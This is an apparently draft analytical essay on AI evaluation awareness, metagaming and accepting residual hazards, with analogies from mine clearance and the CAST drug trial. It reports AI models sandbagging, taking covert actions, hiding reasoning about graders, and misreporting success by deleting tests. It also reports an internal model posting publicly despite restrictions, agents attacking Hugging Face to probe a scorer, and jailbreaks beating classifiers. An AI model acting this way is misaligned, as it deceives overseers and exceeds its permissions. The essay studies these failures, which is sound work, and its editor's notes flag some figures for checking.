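*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. Researchers usually measure awareness by counting how often the chain of thought mentions a test, which misses any recognition that the model does not write down.

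The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an early experiment from May 2025. Researchers from the MATS training programme and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, gave nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and asked them which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. Human reviewers scored 0.996 on the agent transcripts, so those tests were easy for people to spot too. The models also answered "test" too often. The researchers asked the models directly, so the experiment doesn't show how often models recognise tests unprompted.

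Newer models are better at detecting when they are being tested. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI finds that its stronger models more easily detect inconsistent replies from tools, synthetic data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular response. A test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next, so passing it can become weaker evidence over time even if the test stays the same.

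Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by the head of Apollo Research, describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which Anthropic's researchers found and suppressed patterns of internal activity associated with ideas such as "fake or suspicious content". The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that recognising tests had been improving its behaviour. But a model that is worse at noticing suspicious content may also be easier to lead into misbehaviour, which could explain part of the change.

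According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. It also discusses *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing worse in a test. When a test checks for a dangerous skill, a low score is a pass, so a model that sandbagged could pass and keep the skill.

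### The anti-scheming study

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in September 2025 by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, examines whether training can stop a model from scheming and whether tests can show that the training worked. Scheming is hard to observe directly, so the researchers targeted *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini, to consult written principles against covert action and deception before acting.

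The researchers then ran 26 evaluations, with more than 180 scenarios, that differed greatly from the training material. Covert actions fell from 13% of runs to 0.4% for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The improvement therefore extended beyond familiar prompts. But the trained models wrote more often that they were in a test.

To test whether awareness of being tested affected behaviour, the researchers edited the models' reasoning to show or not show this awareness, then let the models continue from the edited text. Covert actions became rarer when the reasoning showed awareness and more common when it did not. Awareness was therefore a cause of good behaviour in these tests, and the researchers could not rule out that it produced part of the fall in covert actions.

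A rough calculation shows how large that part could be. Suppose the trained o3 recognises a share *a* of the tests and never acts covertly in those. All its covert actions then occur in the other runs, where their rate is:

rate without recognition = 0.4% / (1 − *a*)

| Share of tests recognised | Covert actions in the other runs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 97% | about 13% |

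If the model recognised half the tests, the rate in the rest would still be far below 13%. The model would have to recognise about 97% of the tests for the training to have done nothing except make it better at spotting them. That share would be even higher if the untrained model also behaved better when it recognised a test, because its rate on the tests it didn't recognise would then have been above 13%.

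The training probably reduced covert action, but by an unknown amount. If the model recognised 90% of the tests as tests, the rate that matters for real use would be ten times the headline rate. The model could have recognised that many without writing it down. The calculation also assumes that the recognised tests were otherwise like the rest. If the model mainly failed to recognise tests that offered little temptation, even the figures in the table are too low. Because the scenarios were built to tempt the model, neither 13% nor 0.4% is an estimate of how often o3 acts covertly in ordinary use.

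### Metagaming

In a tabletop role-playing game, a player is metagaming when they use knowledge from outside the story to choose a move. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, apply the word to models that reason about how they are graded or overseen when the scenario itself does not supply that information. The idea is broader than evaluation awareness because it also covers real use, such as when a model obeys a user only because a monitor might catch it disobeying. A metagaming model may also be wrong about what the grader wants.

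The two researchers tracked this reasoning during a stage of o3's training that rewarded the model for solving problems and came before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the stage included no alignment tasks. Metagaming in the broader sense also increased on tests of skill. One likely explanation for the increase is that working out how a task is graded helps a model earn rewards. Longer reasoning does not explain it, because in one test metagaming became more common while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

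Later training, including safety training, did not reliably remove the habit. In a test with an impossible programming task, where the temptation is to claim falsely to have finished, metagaming barely fell, from 62.1% of runs to 58.3%. Two other tests changed much more between the end of the first stage and the released model:

| Test | Metagaming | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A high score would stop the model's release, so it has a reason to underperform | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
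| A reading exceeds the permitted limit, so the model has a reason to falsify the log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

The result for the falsified log looks like a nearly complete correction. Schoen and Nitishinskaya offer two explanations. The model may have learned to keep honest logs for the right reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about graders. In the second case, the hazard would remain and be harder to see. The test result would be the same in either case, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right. Punishing the visible reasoning could teach the model to hide it, so the researchers want to develop other ways of detecting metagaming while models still write it down.

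A high rate of metagaming does not prove that a pass is false. In several tests, o3 reasoned a great deal about graders but misbehaved as often as before. However, a model's good behaviour may depend on whether it believes it is being overseen. It might behave well wherever it expects someone to check its work, then misbehave in a company that handles sensitive data because it infers that nobody keeps records there.

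Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of a separate sample of ChatGPT's turns. These figures include only metagaming that the models expressed in writing and the reviewers recognised.

### A long-running model in internal use

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that when staff used the model under monitoring, it misbehaved in ways that the company's pre-release tests had not caught.

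In one case, OpenAI staff had a model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The contest's instructions were to post results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model did that, although OpenAI had restricted its access to the outside world. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task. This one took about an hour to do it, so a thirty-minute test would have recorded no violation.

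The post also had consequences that a post on a simulated GitHub could not have had. OpenAI withdrew it quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method, and a series of record-setting entries later cited it.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. OpenAI concluded that each step of a long task can look acceptable even when the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. Tests and safeguards that check actions one at a time can both miss this.

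OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it. Staff then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The company restored limited access, and by 20 July it had gone several weeks without seeing a serious violation.

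OpenAI also claims that improving the model's results on the incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in use. If so, these tests measured something that the earlier ones had missed, which is plausible because they came from real failures. But OpenAI gives no figures, and it changed the training, the monitoring and the users' controls at about the same time. A way to isolate the effect of the training would be to count every unwanted action the model attempts, including those the monitor stops, before and after the training. This would be safer than removing the monitor, which would have been reckless.

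Schoen and Nitishinskaya's work suggests that if developers turn every incident they catch into a test and train models to pass it, they may favour models whose misbehaviour they do not catch. The number of recorded incidents could then fall because models are safer or because their misbehaviour is harder to detect. This is a conjecture about future models, and OpenAI's account contains no evidence that it happened here.

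On the date of this account, OpenAI also found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, that month. The agents had been taking a cybersecurity skills test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. An accurate score would have measured the agents' skill but not whether the test was safe to run, which depended on whether the agents would stay inside it.

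### Better behaviour in use than in a test

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared the results of a test of whether an agent respects warnings it meets during a long task with behaviour in similar situations in anonymised Codex records. All six OpenAI models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. Most worries about evaluation awareness assume the opposite, that models behave better in tests than elsewhere.

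The reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases, depending on the model. Even the lowest rate in the real cases is far above the 0.01% of Codex conversations in which reviewers had confirmed metagaming in March. However, the models and methods differed, and Hsu and Arnesen looked only at situations involving warnings, which probably make a model more suspicious than routine programming does.

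The purpose that a model attributed to the test mattered most. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page to take control of an agent. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a prompt injection may conclude that it should ignore the warning. Models succeeded in 61.3% of the runs in which they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those in which they took it to be about resisting prompt injection. The overall success rate was 46.1%.

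Those figures alone could reflect some other difference between the runs, so Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models. Telling them only that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them its correct purpose raised success substantially, and telling them the wrong purpose lowered it. This is good evidence that a model's belief about the purpose of a test can change the result.

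Wrong guesses probably do not explain the whole gap. If all runs had succeeded at the same rate as those with the correct guess, the overall rate would have risen by about 15 points, less than half of the largest difference. Imperfect matching between the test and the real cases may explain some of the rest. Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that the matching is approximate and that six models are a small sample.

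The result is compatible with the anti-scheming study. In both, models that recognised a test tended to do what they thought it rewarded. In the anti-scheming tests that usually meant behaving well, but in the warnings test many models guessed wrong. The appearance of a test can even bring out harmful behaviour. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model trained on flawed tasks complied with harmful requests when it expected to be graded. A developer therefore cannot correct for evaluation awareness by marking down every good result by a fixed amount.

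Models can behave better in use than in tests and still behave poorly. If 46.1% is the average for the six models, then even with the largest gap their average success in real cases would be below 84%, and they would have failed to respect more than 16% of the warnings. Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the AI research organisation Transluce. About 2% of the sessions contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. In one session, an agent deleted a software test it could not convert, then announced that it had converted the set. The sessions came from a public dataset and Transluce's own work, so rates may differ for other users.

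In December 2026 OpenAI described three kinds of evidence that it uses to measure alignment:

- *Fixed tests* let it compare models and notice when a new one is worse, but models can reason about the grading.
- *Observation during training and use* shows what models do in real work. OpenAI also simulates use from past conversations, though an inconsistent reply from a simulated tool can reveal that the situation is artificial.
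- *Adversarial audits* use AI agents with a large computing budget to search for failures. They have found models that fabricated records without telling the user, but a search for the worst cases does not show how common they are.

Records of real use are the best way to correct for unrealistic tests, but they contain private conversations, and OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot see them. In November 2026 it agreed to give four outside organisations access to some of its models, training data and monitoring systems. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo Research, one of the four, plans to use evidence from training, tests and internal use to examine whether models have tried to undermine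 their developers' control, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

<!-- Editor's note, not for print: the September 2025 anti-scheming paper was not among the supplied pages. Its figures (13% to 0.4%, 8.7% to 0.3%, 26 evaluations, more than 180 scenarios) and the description of the edited reasoning come from background knowledge and need checking. The METR figures and the 20 July finding on Hugging Face come from the state-of-AI summary, not from an opened report. -->

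## When leaving a hazard in place is defensible

Many waterworks store enough chlorine to kill people living nearby. An inspector who finds the tank sound leaves the chlorine in place. The inspection meets all four conditions for passing an evaluation while the hazard remains, but few people would call it a failure, because the town needs the chlorine to kill germs in its water.

Work that meets the four conditions can therefore be sensible. People who defend leaving a hazard in place usually argue that its root cause is a matter of opinion, that they have the hazard under control, or that they can be held responsible only for a narrower target. Each argument has merit, but people also use each to excuse too much.

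### Choosing where to stop asking why

Critics of a narrow target often complain that it left the root cause untouched. Defenders can reply that every cause has earlier causes, so an investigator must stop somewhere and partly chooses where. Anyone who looks further back can then say of almost any success that the real problem remains.

Root cause analysis, a method that hospitals and many companies use after accidents, leaves much room for this choice. *Improving Fidelity of Translation of the Stepping On Falls Prevention Program* describes the "five whys" technique, in which a team works backwards from a problem, repeatedly asking why it happened, until it finds one or more causes that, if corrected, should keep the problem from recurring. But the fifth answer isn't necessarily more fundamental than the fourth or the sixth.

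Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that investigators often stop tracing an accident's causes when they reach an event that looks familiar or that they know how to correct, or when the information runs out. One of her examples is the 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India, where water got into a chemical tank at a pesticide plant and the escaping gas killed thousands of people. Investigators could blame a worker for washing out pipes without fitting a disc to hold back the water, the managers who had shut down the tank's refrigeration, or the decision to store so much of the chemical.

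Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) studied accident investigation manuals in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*. They concluded that each manual assumes a model of how accidents happen, and that the causes investigators report reflect that model. Hollnagel has argued elsewhere that investigators construct causes rather than find them.

In *The Problem with Root Cause Analysis* (2017), Peerally, Carr and colleagues criticise how health services use the method, partly because its name encourages a search for a single cause. The remedies are often weak too. In a study by Kellogg and colleagues, cited in *Rebuilding trust in just culture*, the most common remedies were training and reinforcing existing policy, and few involved redesigning a process.

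Defenders of root cause analysis can call this a caricature. *Root causes and fields of action to address unplanned hospitalisation*, which applies the method to long-term care, assumes that several causes add up to a serious event. Some stopping points are also more useful than others. Britain required clinical teams to analyse every hospital-acquired bloodstream infection with MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium. *Preventing healthcare-associated MRSA bacteremia* calls this a cornerstone of the country's success against MRSA, though hospitals took other measures at the same time. When a hospital elsewhere copied the scheme, its front-line staff did not take it up, and the analyses happened only once the infection control team took charge.

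Choosing a root cause is partly a matter of judgement, though an evaluator can test the choice by asking whether removing the proposed cause would prevent the harm. The role of judgement is a good defence against someone who faults the tubewells for leaving rural Bangladesh poor. But it does not excuse overlooking the arsenic, because a chemist can find arsenic in a well without explaining why it is there or why nobody looked for it.

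### Controlling a hazard without removing it

A hazard may do little harm if something reliable keeps people away from it. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US government's research institute for workplace safety, ranks five kinds of control by how well they generally work. An invented factory that cleans metal parts in a bath of toxic solvent could use any of them:

| Control | What the factory might do | What has to keep working |
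|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Buy parts that arrive clean | Nothing, unless the process changes again |
| Substitution | Switch to a safer cleaning fluid | The buying rules, and checks on the new fluid's own hazards |
| Engineering controls | Enclose the bath and extract the fumes | Seals, fans and filters |
| Administrative controls | Limit each worker's time at the bath | Training, supervision and records |
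| Personal protective equipment | Give workers respirators | Fit, fresh filters, and every worker's cooperation on every shift |

Removing the solvent means a broken fan can't expose workers to it. The measures lower in the table leave the solvent in place and just as toxic, so the workers' safety depends on equipment or habits that can fail without anyone noticing.

Suppose an extraction fan has a 2% chance each month of failing silently. If an engineer tests it every month and repairs any failure at once, it will be out of action about 1% of the time. With yearly tests, that rises to about 11%. If nobody tests the fan after installing it, it has a 70% chance of failing within five years. In all three cases, an inspector could have correctly passed the fan on its first day, so a pass for a controlled hazard needs an expiry date.

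One objection to leaving a hazard in place is that employers will call it "controlled" because respirators are cheap. An older version of *Hierarchy of Controls* gives these employers some support, since it says that elimination and substitution tend to be the hardest measures to add to an existing process. But it adds that both may be simple and inexpensive while the process is being designed. An employer who says that removing a hazard would cost too much may be right only because nobody considered removing it at that stage.

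Some hazards have to stay. Shift work, for example, can be difficult or impossible to eliminate, according to NIOSH. A hospital can't close at night, but it can plan its rotas to give nurses time to recover. *Hazard Prevention and Control*, guidance from the American workplace safety regulator OSHA, tells employers to choose the most feasible, effective and permanent controls. By that standard, an employer who relies on respirators should be able to explain why enclosing the source of the hazard was not feasible.

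### Targets that somebody can answer for

It is fair to hold a contractor to account only if the contractor knew in advance what would count as success, the contractor could achieve it, and someone else can check the result. "Search this field to a depth of 13 centimetres" meets all three conditions, but "make this district safe" meets none of them. A supervisor who insists on the broader target may be unable to hold anyone responsible.

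This is a good argument for narrow contracts but a poor one for narrow certificates. Someone who pays a firm to search one field should not tell the village that all its land is safe. Narrow targets can also leave nobody responsible for a hazard, as in the humanitarian mandate argument, when each agency answers for its own task and nobody answers for attacks on civilians. A defender can reply that someone, usually a government, should be made responsible for whatever falls outside the contracts. That reply is convincing only where the government has accepted the responsibility and has the staff and money to act on it.

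### Mine clearance and residual risk

The international standards for humanitarian mine clearance openly accept that some explosives will remain. *All Reasonable Effort (ARE)* (2021), an advisory note from the United Nations Mine Action Service (UNMAS), defines *all reasonable effort* as the minimum acceptable effort to identify and record contaminated areas, or to remove explosives or the suspicion that they are present. A programme has made that effort when committing more resources would be unreasonable for the results expected. The risk that remains afterwards is called *residual risk*.

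Each country's mine action authority decides what "all reasonable effort" means in practice, including how deep deminers must search and how small an object they must be able to find. Land can therefore pass with a mine still buried below the required depth. The definition is somewhat circular, because the effort is sufficient once the authority considers more effort unreasonable. *Residual Risk Management*, published by GICHD, a demining centre in Geneva, concedes that it is unclear what all reasonable effort requires when surveying land.

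According to UNMAS, the definition of residual risk does not change treaty obligations to clear mines, and difficult terrain is not a valid reason to stop work. Insecurity can justify a delay. A government therefore cannot describe a known minefield as residual risk merely because clearing it would be difficult.

Mine clearance also shows how measuring progress too narrowly can encourage the wrong work. The area cleared is easy to count, and deminers can clear an empty field faster than a mined one because they don't have to stop and destroy anything. Surveyors historically exaggerated the size of contaminated areas, which gave deminers plenty of empty land to search. UNMAS describes a fictional country, based on real experience, where teams found no mines in over 60% of completed clearance tasks. The area cleared in such a country could rise every year while people elsewhere waited for real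 minefields to be cleared.

*Land release* is meant to prevent this waste by using evidence to decide where deminers need to dig. In a *non-technical survey*, a team studies records, interviews residents and looks for signs of explosives. If the suspicion proves unfounded, the authority cancels the hazardous area. In a *technical survey*, people, dogs or machines search the ground, and the authority can release the parts where they find no evidence of explosives. Deminers then need to fully clear only the remaining land.

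Under the note's sample criteria, an authority might cancel land that farmers have cultivated for three years to a depth of 10 cm, if at least two informants besides the landowner confirm it. It might release land after deminers have systematically searched at least 25% of a hazardous area and found nothing.

The strength of the evidence from that second criterion depends on how many mines there might be. Suppose deminers search a quarter of the area and find every mine in that quarter. If 20 mines are scattered at random across the whole area, the chance of missing them all is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. If there is only one mine, the chance is 75%. An empty area always passes, so these are also the likelihood ratios of a pass for a mined area versus an empty one. A pass is therefore strong evidence against a dense minefield but weak evidence against a single stray mine. The fictional country's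 mines were scattered at low density, which is partly why its surveys performed so badly.

Surveys now account for most of the land that countries release. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reports that members of the mine ban treaty released 1,114.82 square kilometres in 2024, 80% of it through non-technical survey, and destroyed at least 105,640 antipersonnel mines. Most of this land was therefore released by correcting the map. People got back land they had been afraid to use, which can matter a great deal to a farmer, but the ground was no safer because it had presumably never held any mines.

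The change can be abrupt. Mine Action Review's *Clearing Cluster Munition Remnants 2026* (2026) gives these figures for Ukraine, in square kilometres:

| Method of release | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-technical survey | 7.01 | 98.39 |
| Technical survey | 4.5 | 10.96 |
| Clearance | 11 | 4.19 |

The total rose fivefold while the area cleared fell by more than half. The comparison is rough because the data come from different sources, and the 2024 survey figures cover all explosives while the 2025 figures cover only cluster munitions. Still, it would be badly misleading to treat the total as a measure of explosives removed.

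Deminers worldwide cleared 175.39 square kilometres and destroyed 131,190 antipersonnel mines in 2024, according to *2025 clearing the mines report out now* (2025), a summary by the clearance charity Mines Advisory Group (MAG). In 2025, they cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 mines (MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026)). The number of mines destroyed per square kilometre cleared fell from about 750 to roughly 700. Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than the year before (MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026)).

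A revised international standard, adopted in January 2026, now lets authorities release land whenever the evidence meets national criteria, regardless of which activity produced it. At a meeting of mine action directors that April, James Cowan, head of the HALO Trust, a large demining charity, called the standard "a permission structure" for acting on evidence instead of fear, according to UNMAS's report of the meeting, *One Humanity* (2026). The World Food Programme asked whether mine action was "too slow, too safe, or too expensive".

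That can be a fair question, since excessive caution in one field leaves people in danger in another. But the sector is short of money, and HALO's workforce had fallen from about 11,500 to 7,500 in less than 18 months. An authority that can't afford clearance has a reason to find weak evidence convincing. The director of Syria's new mine action centre told the meeting that his main difficulty was speeding up the work while basing every decision on evidence.

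Responsibility is clearer here than in most of the earlier cases. A demining organisation is responsible for the land it has been assigned, and the state takes responsibility back when the work is finished. In the fictional country, someone found a mine near a community where deminers had worked. The investigation cleared the deminers because their records showed that the mine lay outside their assigned area. The narrow target protected deminers who had done their job, and the authority still took responsibility for the gap by reviewing its standard for non-technical survey, including the criteria for cancelling land.

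UNMAS also expects countries that accept residual risk to commit to further work by setting up a permanent service, often within the police or emergency services, to deal with explosives found later. It treats a failure to plan for this as a failure to make all reasonable effort.

### An AI model with a dangerous capability

AI developers sometimes keep a dangerous capability on purpose, because the knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon can also help a researcher develop a vaccine. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. It therefore added stricter safeguards, and its claim that the model was safe to release depended on them, because it had not claimed that the capability was absent.

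The hierarchy of controls fits this case fairly well. Filtering dangerous texts out of the training data comes close to elimination. Software that blocks harmful requests is like an engineering control, and checks on who may use the model are administrative controls. Screening orders for synthetic DNA protects people after a model has given help.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested one such safeguard, a pair of smaller models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers. The safeguard cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial attacks from 86% to 4.4%. But in a public challenge that February, four participants got past all eight levels.

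An extraction fan wears out, but blocking software faces attackers who are trying to defeat it. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt on a safeguard has an independent 4.4% chance of success. An attacker whose account the developer closes after three blocked attempts would get through about 13% of the time, while one who could make a hundred attempts would get through 99% of the time. The protection from the blocking software therefore depends on the monitoring behind it, and an attacker who can easily open new accounts weakens both.

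The safeguards can also fail together. Someone who steals the model's weights can run the model without the screening software or account checks, and can try to train away its refusals. A test that sends harmful requests to the public version would still give excellent results after such a theft. Evaluators therefore also need to examine the developer's security and know what the model can do with its safeguards off.

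Keeping the capability can still be defensible. A developer can argue that removing the knowledge would sacrifice large benefits to medicine. But this argument depends on safeguards that the developer must maintain for as long as anyone can access the model. It is much weaker for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot repair a safeguard on someone else's computer.

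### Conditions for accepting a hazard that remains

These cases suggest four conditions for leaving a hazard in place:

1. *It is named.* The certificate identifies the hazard that remains, as well as the target that the work met.
2. *It is controlled.* Something keeps the risk low, and whoever chose a weaker control can explain why a stronger one was impractical.
3. *It is monitored.* A named person or organisation checks the control, looks for signs of harm, and has the authority and money to act.
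4. *The people who bear the risk know about it.* They know early enough, and in enough detail, to protect themselves or object.

The waterworks can meet all of these conditions if it tests its equipment and tells its neighbours what to do if there is a leak. The early tubewells failed the first condition because nobody knew about the arsenic, and so they could not meet the rest. Nobody had therefore accepted the risk, and a later claim that it was worth taking cannot change that. This does not make the engineers of the 1970s negligent.

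A warning is enough only if people have a practical alternative. Painting a pump red warns a family about arsenic in their well, but it doesn't control the hazard. Most Araihazar households that knew their well contained arsenic kept drinking from it.

Someone must be responsible for monitoring even while the danger is uncertain. According to EPA Victoria's *Guide to the duty to manage contaminated land* (2022), whoever manages or controls contaminated land in the Australian state of Victoria must take reasonably practicable measures to minimise the risk to health and the environment. EPA Victoria also applies this duty to potentially contaminated land, so a landowner can't avoid it by not testing the soil.

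The last condition is the hardest to meet, because knowing about a risk is different from agreeing to it. When deminers hand over land, UNMAS asks for a record that the community was involved and acknowledges the land's final status, and it stresses that people must understand what they are signing. Even so, a farmer with no other land may sign because the alternative is hunger. If AI developers publish a full account of a weakness, they could help attackers, but they can still tell the public that the hazard exists and let independent evaluators examine the details.

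A hazard could meet all four conditions and still be too dangerous to keep, because the conditions don't set a limit on acceptable risk. GICHD leaves that decision to authorities and stakeholders, who are supposed to agree on a "tolerable" level. Authorities deciding about a field can at least talk to the people who will plough it. The stakeholders in a model that could help someone start a pandemic include almost everyone, and nobody has a good way to consult them.

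<!-- Editor's note, not for print: the accounts of Leveson, Lundberg and colleagues, Hollnagel, Peerally and colleagues, Claude Opus 4's safeguards and Constitutional Classifiers come from background knowledge, not from the supplied pages, and need checking. -->

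## How evaluators can detect the gap

Nobody can control or monitor a hazard that every evaluation so far has missed. An evaluator who suspects that a target is too narrow can use six steps to look for the gap, ordered roughly from least to most effort. The first two need only a few people and a few days, but the last can take years.

### 1. Write down the hazard before choosing the metric

People tend to describe a hazard differently once they know what they can measure. A team that already has a test for bacteria will probably write that the hazard is bacteria. If the planners in Bangladesh had first written "water that makes people ill", they would have had a reason to go through the WHO's drinking water limits, which covered arsenic, and ask which ones nobody was checking.

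The description of the hazard should state who could be hurt and how, without mentioning any test. For example, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the model Claude Mythos Preview, begins by describing how a model with access to an organisation's systems could tamper with them, or with the organisation's decisions, in ways that make serious harm more likely later. Before presenting any evidence, it then names six pathways, such as planting weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of future models. Readers can compare the evidence with each pathway and see if any has little support. The document excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people, so its conclusion that the risk is "very low" does not cover them.

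This step takes little more than a few meetings, though they may be uncomfortable. The officials responsible for Kandahar's power projects would have had to agree on whether they were fighting an insurgency or developing an economy.

Writing the hazard down can't reveal a danger nobody has imagined. A broad description helps, but if it is too broad, no work could ever succeed. Showing the description to the people who would suffer the harm also helps, since they may know of dangers that the planners do not.

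### 2. Trace the path from the activity to the harm

The evaluator next writes out, step by step, how the work is supposed to reduce the harm, and asks whether each metric could improve while the hazard stayed the same.

In the 1980s, doctors had a persuasive explanation for why many people died suddenly after surviving a heart attack. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts that a heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, which makes extra heartbeats common. These can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so they seemed likely to prevent deaths too.

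The path therefore ran from a damaged heart to extra beats, then to fibrillation, then to death. The metric, extra beats per hour, could improve without making the patient safer. If the damaged tissue caused both the extra beats and the fibrillation, a drug might stop the first and not the second. The drug might also harm the heart in a way that did not affect the count. An evaluator could have raised both possibilities without collecting any data.

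The same exercise is useful for AI. Anthropic points out that a model causes harm only if it attempts something harmful and the attempt succeeds, and it assesses these two conditions separately. A count of the attempts a monitor has blocked does not fully measure either condition, because it omits those the monitor missed.

Tracing the path takes a day or two with someone who knows the subject, but it produces suspicions rather than findings. A determined critic can imagine how almost any metric could mislead, so the evaluator has to judge which possibilities are likely enough to test.

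### 3. Test whether the metric predicts the harm

Medical researchers often face this problem because the outcomes that matter to patients can take years to appear. They instead measure *surrogate endpoints* that stand in for those outcomes, such as blood pressure for strokes. The count of extra heartbeats was a surrogate endpoint for sudden death, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether reducing it saved lives.

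CAST began enrolling patients at 27 clinical centres in June 1987, according to Veeva's copy of the trial's registry entry. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, gives the entry criteria as a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and at least six extra heartbeats an hour. Doctors first gave patients the drugs openly to find out who responded. They then randomly assigned the responders to a drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which each patient received.

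Everyone who entered the main trial had therefore already met the narrow target, since a drug had suppressed their extra beats. In April 1989 a safety board reviewed the deaths so far, and the investigators stopped using two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, the final figures for those two drugs were:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
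|---|---|---|
| Irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The totals, which NEJM Journal Watch also reports, mean that 8.3% of the patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5% of those on a placebo, or one extra death for about every 21 patients treated. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that the investigators kept testing the third drug, moricizine, but later stopped that too because more patients were dying on it.

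Heart attack survivors with many extra heartbeats did die more often than those with few. But this evidence came from patients whose extra beats nobody had suppressed, so it did not show what would happen when a drug reduced the number.

#### The Prentice criteria

In 1989, the year the first drugs were stopped, the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a valid surrogate would have to do. As *Informed decision-making* explains, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Write λ(*t*) for the death rate at time *t* among patients still alive, *S* for the history of the surrogate up to that time, and *Z* for the treatment a patient received. Two of the criteria are then:

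λ(*t* | *S*, *Z*) = λ(*t* | *S*)

λ(*t* | *S*) ≠ λ(*t*)

The first line requires that, once we know the surrogate, learning which treatment the patient received adds no information about the death rate. This is much more demanding than the second line, which requires the surrogate to carry some information about the death rate. Prentice also required an effect on the surrogate to produce an effect on the average risk of the true outcome.

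Suppose two patients each have two extra heartbeats an hour, but one takes flecainide and the other takes a placebo. If the drug affected survival only by changing the number of extra beats, they would have the same chance of dying. In CAST, the drugs reduced extra beats but more than doubled the share of patients who died. If fewer extra beats normally go with fewer deaths, the drugs must have affected survival in some way other than reducing extra beats.

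Researchers often check the criteria with a trial's results. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, lists four conditions:

1. The treatment improves the true outcome.
2. It improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the true outcome are correlated.
4. The treatment's effect on the true outcome is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the surrogate.

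A weakness of the last condition is that a small trial may have too little data to detect a remaining effect. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes Prentice's main requirement as probably unrealistic, since a surrogate would have to capture the treatment's effect perfectly. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for people planning trials, calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

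Evaluators outside medicine can use the central comparison too. Suppose two AI models get the same refusal score, but developers trained only one on prompts like those in the test. If the score measures the hazard, the two models should cause harm at about the same rate in use. If the trained model causes harm more often, its score overstates its safety.

#### What this step costs

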